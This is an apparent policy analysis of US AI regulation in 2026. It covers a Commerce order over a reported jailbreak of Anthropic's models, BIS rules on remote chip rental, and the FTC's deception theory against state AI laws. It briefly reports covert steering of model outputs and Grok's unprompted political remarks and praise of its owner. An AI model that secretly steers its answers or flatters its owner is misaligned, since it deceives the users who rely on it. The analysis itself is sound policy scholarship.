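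### The order to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, the letter required it to cut off all foreign nationals, in America or abroad, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Because the company can't reliably sort its users by nationality, it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

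The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. According to both Rozenshtein and Just Security, Commerce probably relied on ECRA and used an is-informed letter.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government knew about these before Fable's release, and that they were also in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

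Outsiders can't settle this factual dispute, but the order is an odd response to the danger whichever side is right. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it, yet the order as Anthropic described it would have cut off a nurse in Manchester while leaving an American criminal with full access. Export law can't easily do better, because it deals with foreigners and borders and gives Commerce no general power over what Americans do with a product at home. American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users.

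The order's legal strength depends on what Commerce was trying to control. If the order covered only the model weights, it had a fairly strong legal basis, but it would have affected only Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, because ordinary users never receive the weights. That June, Commerce's regulations still included a category for weights, under the Diffusion Rule, which Commerce was refusing to enforce. A control on dangerous answers would have depended on how well Anthropic's filters worked. A control on all foreign use, which is what Anthropic described, conflicts with the position BIS took in 2009.

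An is-informed letter may also have been the wrong instrument. Just Security ties these letters to weapons of mass destruction, and a hacking tool isn't obviously one. BIS's regulations also allow them for some other purposes, including certain military uses. Without the letter's text, nobody outside the dispute can check which purpose it cited, or whether it was an is-informed letter at all.

The order could also have made the models harder to fix. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees might have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to solve the problem, and that a lasting ban would make it very difficult for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

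Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, according to a later Lawfare article. Anthropic and the government had both signalled that they wanted a quick resolution. With access restored, a judge might well have dismissed a lawsuit over the order as moot. The theory behind the order therefore remains untested, and Commerce could use it again.

### Renting chips in other countries

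A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips has been able to rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a new rule from November 2026, takes the more careful approach of restricting these rentals without calling them exports.

The rule uses an end-use control, so whether an item needs a licence depends on what someone will do with it. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule therefore still regulates the movement of chips, and the rental of computing power only determines whether that movement needs a licence.

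"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The measure is based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. According to Morrison Foerster, operators must add together the processing performance of data centres that they run as a linked system. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks.

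Suppose an operator in Japan imports 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips stay in Japan, but a change in an item's use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence before it begins the rental. This is a much sounder basis for requiring a licence than treating the Shanghai company's log-in as an export from the United States.

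Existing arrangements are harder to bring within the law. A data centre that was providing this much computing power to a Chinese company before the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The export happened years ago and the use has not changed, so it isn't clear what the licence would be for. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments as "contestable". Many operators will probably apply anyway, because they want to buy more American chips. Parrillo likewise found that some companies follow guidance because they need their regulator's approval.

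The approach also seems to leave a gap for chips in the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia that have never left the country, there has been no export, reexport or in-country transfer that could require a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies its authority for the new control by calling it "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required a licence to send these chips to Chinese companies' own operations abroad. ECRA supports this argument well. According to BIS's November notice on affiliates, one section of the Act authorises controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Another lets the government list end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy and restrict shipments for those uses. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned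 it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This would make it harder for the government to argue in court that the rule reflected BIS's long experience of export licensing.

### What the House bill implies

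In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill had not become law when Rozenshtein wrote in June. The November rule is indirect, as one would expect from an agency that still lacked express power over remote access.

Opponents of a control on remote use can argue that the House would not have passed the bill if Commerce already had this power. Rozenshtein leans toward this view, writing that the House "felt it necessary" to act because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to online software. Supporters can answer that legislatures often remove doubt by confirming a power an agency already has, and that a clear statute saves the agency from defending its reliance on an old one.

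The bill is weak evidence for either side, because one chamber's vote in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant in 2018, and members may have had both reasons for supporting it. BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014 are much better evidence that the power was missing, because they come from the agency that would have benefited from having it.

The bill could matter more if it fails than if it passes. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court treated Congress's failure to pass legislation as evidence against the agency's claim of authority. An agency that asks Congress to confirm its authority and doesn't get that confirmation may therefore have a weaker claim than if it had never asked. That gives officials a reason to act before asking Congress, though Congress is unlikely to welcome it.

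### Why the courts may never decide

Section 1762(a) of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the notice-and-comment requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore issue an interim final rule without having to show good cause. The section also exempts these decisions from the APA's chapter on judicial review, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

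A company can still claim that Commerce has violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but the second claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not let Commerce restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restrictions, holding that the company could not sue under the APA and had to show that Commerce had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The Supreme Court has since compared claims that an agency acted outside its powers to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

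*Loper Bright* may not help challengers either. The Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's instruction that judges decide questions of law, which is in the chapter that ECRA excludes. If a judge asks only whether Commerce has plainly exceeded its powers, a doubtful reading of "export" could survive even if the judge thinks another is better.

A ruling on the ordinary meaning of "export" would most likely come from a criminal case. If the government prosecuted a company for letting foreigners use a model without a licence, the company could argue that it had exported nothing, and the judge would have to decide. Zenith won its radio case in 1926 in much the same way. But few companies will risk prosecution to find out what the law is, and the government can avoid a ruling by not prosecuting.

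Only the government enforces the Export Control Reform Act, so private lawsuits won't settle whether remote use of a model is an export. Authors can sue AI companies for copyright infringement without waiting for the Copyright Office, but no private party can sue Anthropic for exporting a model. If the Bureau of Industry and Security waited for a court to decide the question, it could wait indefinitely.

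Acting might not get BIS a court ruling either. In that case, A and W both have no limit in the model of acting and waiting, so the chance of winning in court (p) and the burden of undoing a rule that a court strikes down no longer affect the result. An agency would act whenever it expected the rule to do more good than harm. The danger is that the agency makes this estimate itself and no judge checks its legal authority, though an election did act as a check on the Diffusion Rule.

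### Security and the rule of law

Acting fast makes the most sense when the harm is permanent. A foreign government that gets a model's weights can keep them, and changing a regulation won't bring back chips already delivered to a data centre. Advance notice of a control may also encourage buyers to stockpile. In the 1970s, judges accepted a similar argument for skipping public comment on oil price controls. BIS fears that foreign companies will use rented chips to train models that support weapons development and cyberattacks. If Sacks was right about Fable, even a 30-day comment period would have left a dangerous tool online throughout.

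The case for skipping comments on the chip rule is weaker. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes "China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). If the problem was years old, BIS had time to ask for comments first. It had been promising a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, and a rule proposed that summer could have been final well before November 2026. The Diffusion Rule had given companies four months to comment and prepare, despite the risk of stockpiling.

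The rule-of-law objection is mainly about the Anthropic order. Just Security notes that Commerce had used "is informed" letters before, but never this broadly, and that the department did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, which led some to suspect that the government was targeting it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

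None of this proves that the order was a punishment. A real emergency could also involve a company the government disliked, and officials may have learned about Fable's jailbreak first. But Commerce published no standard for comparing Fable with its competitors. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have issued public guidance explaining the threat, the steps Anthropic had to take and the likelihood of similar problems in other models. That would have taken little time, though the government might have had to withhold some technical details.

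Some critics of the order accept that the government needs this kind of power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows that it poses "unacceptable risks", with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. A statute could also let a judge review an emergency order soon after it takes effect, which would preserve most of the government's ability to act quickly.

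The November rule is less open to this objection, because BIS published it and applied it to every exporter. BIS is also taking comments until 19 January 2027, though ECRA's exemption also means it doesn't have to answer them.

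## US consumer and communications regulators and state AI laws

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI and, like BIS, asked for comments that it didn't legally need. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls the request "curious". The FTC argues that an AI company may deceive its customers by secretly steering a model's answers, and that federal law may preempt, or displace, a state law that requires such steering. The FCC has been more cautious. In September 2025, it only asked whether it could preempt state AI laws.

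### What the president ordered

Congress had already considered blocking state AI laws. The Senate rejected a proposed moratorium in July 2025, and in December Republicans left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill (EPIC, 2026). President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which assigned tasks to several parts of the government.

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
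- The Commerce Department had to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome.
- The FTC had to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".
- The FCC had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

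Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* quotes the last three instructions. The request for legislation suggests the White House doubted that the agencies could do the job alone.

The order singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state repealed and replaced in May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Developers must document their systems, and businesses that use them must notify the people affected, according to a joint comment by three advocacy groups (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026).

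The new law also determines how courts divide blame between developer and user in discrimination suits under existing state law. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

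### The FTC's theory

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress added the words about deception in 1938, and the FTC has to fit a secretly adjusted model into that very general category.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) sets out the argument that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as technology and resources allow. Customers reasonably believe this, so a company that trains a model to pursue some other goal without telling them may be deceiving them. The FTC gives the example of a developer who secretly distorts answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

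According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC argues that customers rely on these claims, citing a figure that they accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90% of the time.

Under this theory, hallucinations, the false answers caused by a model's technical limitations, are not deceptive in themselves, but a company must not understate how often they happen. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, adds that the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

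A company may also steer its model openly, but it must tell users prominently enough to change what they expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough. The further the steering departs from users' expectations, the more prominent the notice must be.

The FTC says that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception. It concedes that the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, but the FTC (2026) announced that a law like Colorado's "is impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

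### A hiring model under the deception test

The FTC has used a three-part test for deception since 1983. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer, the customer is acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does.

Suppose a vendor sells Colorado employers a model that predicts which job applicants will do well. In this invented example, the model recommends 40% of the men and 25% of the women, and 70% of its predictions are right. Much of the gap arises because the model penalizes career breaks. The vendor worries that rejected women will sue, so it removes the penalty. The model now recommends 36% of the men and 32% of the women, and its measured accuracy falls to 68%.

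If the vendor tells nobody, the result depends mostly on what it has promised.

1. If its website promises the most accurate ranking that its data can produce, that claim is now false. If the website only promises to help employers "hire great people", the FTC has to show that this implied something about accuracy.
2. An employer could reasonably believe the specific promise. But an employer might also expect any hiring tool on sale in Colorado to take account of discrimination law.
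3. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material. If the claim was only implied, the FTC might need evidence that employers would have chosen differently. Some would have preferred the adjusted model, because it lowers their own risk of a lawsuit.

The FTC would therefore have a plausible case against the vendor that made the specific promise and a weak one against the other.

Suppose the vendor puts a notice on its sales page and above every ranking. The notice explains that the model ignores career breaks to reduce unequal outcomes between men and women, and that this slightly lowers its measured accuracy. Employers then know what they are buying, so the deception charge fails at the first step. The FTC is also concerned with what a company leads people to expect when it uses an AI system on them, and a notice to employers might not reach applicants. But Colorado's law already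 requires employers to notify applicants.

The possibility of disclosure is also the main problem with the preemption argument. A state law conflicts with federal law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Nothing in Colorado's law, as the three groups describe it, stops the vendor from publishing its notice, so the vendor can obey both. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue obstruction instead, on the grounds that Colorado pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That might be true of a large chatbot with thousands of small adjustments, but it is much less convincing for a model with one missing penalty. The FTC could also address the difficulty by explaining what a notice should include.

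The example also shows why "accuracy" is an unclear standard. If managers used to push out women who had taken career breaks, the vendor's records will make such women look like worse employees than they would be under fair managers. The adjusted model could then identify good workers better even though it matches the records less closely. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argues that correcting unlawful bias does not make a model less accurate. This claim is too broad, because some corrections do reduce accuracy, but the FTC is equally wrong to assume that a correction distorts the truth.

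### The evidence of deception

The FTC's evidence about consumers is weak. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, traced the 90% figure to a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report, which found that users checked important facts and claims in 8.7% of conversations with Claude. People who don't check an answer may be busy, lazy or not very interested, so the figure isn't evidence of whether they think the model is neutral.

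Courts also distinguish factual claims from puffery, which is vague boasting that people don't take literally. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that YouTube had broken its promises about free speech, because the promises were too lofty and vague to be false. The FTC relies on similar statements, such as xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the main AI companies tell the public and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement.

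The FTC's best reply is that it doesn't need to prove what consumers in general believe, because it can choose a company that made a specific promise and broke it. It did this when it acted against Workado over claims about the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. But a case like that is ordinary false advertising and would do little to establish that every AI company has implicitly promised neutrality.

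EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. It cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll has much the same weakness as the FTC's figure, because people can want a rule without believing that companies already follow it.

EPIC's argument is stronger when it cites the FTC's own record. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that harmed customers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people, and of failing to test the system's accuracy. EPIC concludes that algorithmic discrimination is probably itself an "unfair" practice under Section 5. If so, a developer that left a discriminatory model alone could also face FTC action. The two positions are compatible if companies both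 fix and disclose bias, but a judge weighing the FTC's view under *Skidmore* might notice the change of emphasis.

### Free speech and vagueness

The FTC has usually avoided judging the content of media. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, refused to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the FTC would have had to evaluate the news itself. Szóka and his TechFreedom colleagues argue that the FTC can't police a chatbot's objectivity without similarly evaluating what it says. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that government may correct the balance of private speech.

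Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation add that the FTC has taken a side, because its examples of improper goals are "equity" and correcting historical injustices. They also object to the disclosure option, since a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They would be more willing to accept rules requiring companies to disclose plain facts, such as the sources of their training data or the standing instructions they give a model.

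The FTC would probably answer that it is only policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The strength of that answer depends on the product. An employer can compare a hiring model's predictions with what happened, so a false claim about them looks like a false claim about a car's fuel consumption. Nobody can measure the neutrality of a chatbot's essay on colonial history that way. The FTC's constitutional position therefore seems strongest for the decision tools that Colorado regulates and weakest for the chatbots described in most of the marketing it quotes.

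A developer could make the First Amendment argument against Colorado as well as the federal government. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* opposes the FTC's proposal, but it also says that Colorado's new law would force companies to train their models in particular ways, add caveats or withhold some outputs.

Several commenters complain that they can't tell what the FTC wants. The FTC admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Arnold & Porter doubts it would be enough for a company to announce that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. The FTC can reply that it has always developed the law of deception case by case, and that the statement imposes no penalties. That is a reasonable legal answer, but it doesn't much help a vendor who has to write a notice.

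Vague standards also make selective enforcement easier. The three groups point out that Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025 and later effusively praised its owner, Elon Musk, yet the FTC took no action. Both episodes happened before the FTC proposed its statement, so they are weak evidence of how the agency would apply it. But if xAI caused them deliberately, they would be among the clearest examples of undisclosed steering.

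### Who can preempt a state law

EPIC and the attorneys general argue that an agency can't preempt state law with a policy statement. The FTC's best reply is that, on its theory, Section 5 itself preempts any state law that requires deception, and the statement only gives notice of that view.

The three groups accept that the FTC may publish its view and test it in court, but they object that the agency has found no state law that requires deception. They also think it relies on the wrong precedent, a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the financing of gas pipelines. In that case, Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities, whereas Section 5 is a general ban on cheating customers. TechFreedom (2026) had made the related point in a March letter to the FTC that state consumer protection laws have long operated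 alongside Section 5, except where the two were incompatible.

The groups also invoke the major questions doctrine. It would seriously threaten an FTC claim of power to set a national accuracy standard for AI, but probably not an FTC lawsuit against one vendor over one false promise.

The critics have the better argument on preemption. The FTC's theory works only if a state law both requires steering and prevents the company from disclosing it. Colorado's law does not appear to prevent disclosure. It also isn't clear that the law requires steering, because its express duties concern documents and notices, and the pressure to adjust a model comes indirectly from the risk of a discrimination suit.

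### Why companies may still pay attention

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still a proposal and has no effective date in the Federal Register. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have finalised it or used it in an enforcement case, and nobody seems to have challenged it in court.

The hiring vendor still faces two possible enforcers. It risks an FTC investigation if it keeps its adjustment secret, and a discrimination suit in Colorado if it restores the penalty for career breaks. Disclosing the adjustment would remove most of both risks, but the vendor may lose customers and give lawyers for rejected men a statement to quote against it.

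The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so judging by fines alone, Colorado's penalties are the bigger threat. But an investigation is expensive even if it leads to no action, and Parrillo found that companies in some industries follow guidance mainly because they fear being accused.

Law firms were already suggesting work for their clients in July. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their public claims about accuracy match what their models are designed to do, and whether they have properly documented decisions about steering. Most of this takes staff time and legal fees. Companies would lose little by abandoning it if the FTC's theory failed, and some of it is sensible anyway. A company that weakened its protections against discrimination to please the FTC would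 do much more harm, mainly to applicants.

The danger for states is that companies will comply half-heartedly with laws that remain in force. States would struggle to get a judge to intervene early, because a proposed statement isn't final, and even a finished one would probably fail the tests for finality and ripeness if it creates no legal duties. When a judge does consider the FTC's theory, it will carry only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

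### The FCC's question

The FCC raised the subject of state AI laws in September 2025, in an inquiry into obstacles to building communications networks. The most obvious legal basis for preempting such laws is Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC preempt state rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a telecommunications service. The FCC has long read that phrase to include rules that materially inhibit a company's ability to compete.

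That theory might work against a state law that stopped a phone company from using AI to route calls. It fits Colorado's law badly, because a rule about hiring software doesn't prevent anyone from offering a phone service. The FCC's reach also narrowed in January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is not a telecommunications service. In December, 23 state attorneys general objected that the FCC had no authority to preempt state AI laws.

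The executive order's national disclosure standard has an even less certain basis. It would apply to AI developers, most of whom provide no communications service, and *Mozilla* had already established that the FCC can't preempt state law without authority from Congress.

The FCC's history also shows the risk for the FTC in relying on a policy statement. When the D.C. Circuit threw out the FCC's order against Comcast in 2010, it wrote that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy". Public Knowledge, one of the groups whose complaint led to that order, now cites the ruling against the FTC. The FTC is in a stronger position than the FCC was because it can enforce Section 5 directly, without drawing authority from the statement, but it would still have to prove deception.

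Companies and states lose little from an inquiry beyond the time they spend on comments. It gives a vendor no new reason to rewrite its notices or ignore Colorado's law, and it gives nobody anything to challenge.

### What kind of case would settle it

Colorado's attorney general could sue a developer after 1 January 2027, and the developer could argue that Section 5 preempts the state law. The judge would have to rule on preemption if the developer had no better defence. An appellate ruling would probably take years and might come from a state court.

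An FTC case is less likely to resolve whether Colorado's law is valid. If the vendor's conduct wasn't deceptive, the FTC loses and there is no conflict with Colorado law. If it was deceptive, the judge can point out that the vendor could have disclosed its adjustment, and need not rule on the Colorado law. The vendor might also settle.

The Justice Department or a developer could instead ask a federal court to block Colorado's law. That would put preemption directly before a judge, who could interpret Section 5 without waiting for the FTC to finish its statement. But a developer would probably add a First Amendment claim, and a ruling on that claim could leave the preemption question open.

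The FCC has the quickest route to a court ruling. If it issued an order preempting a particular state law, the state could challenge the order directly in a federal court of appeals. The FCC would probably lose on its present authority, but states and companies would at least know whether it could preempt the law.
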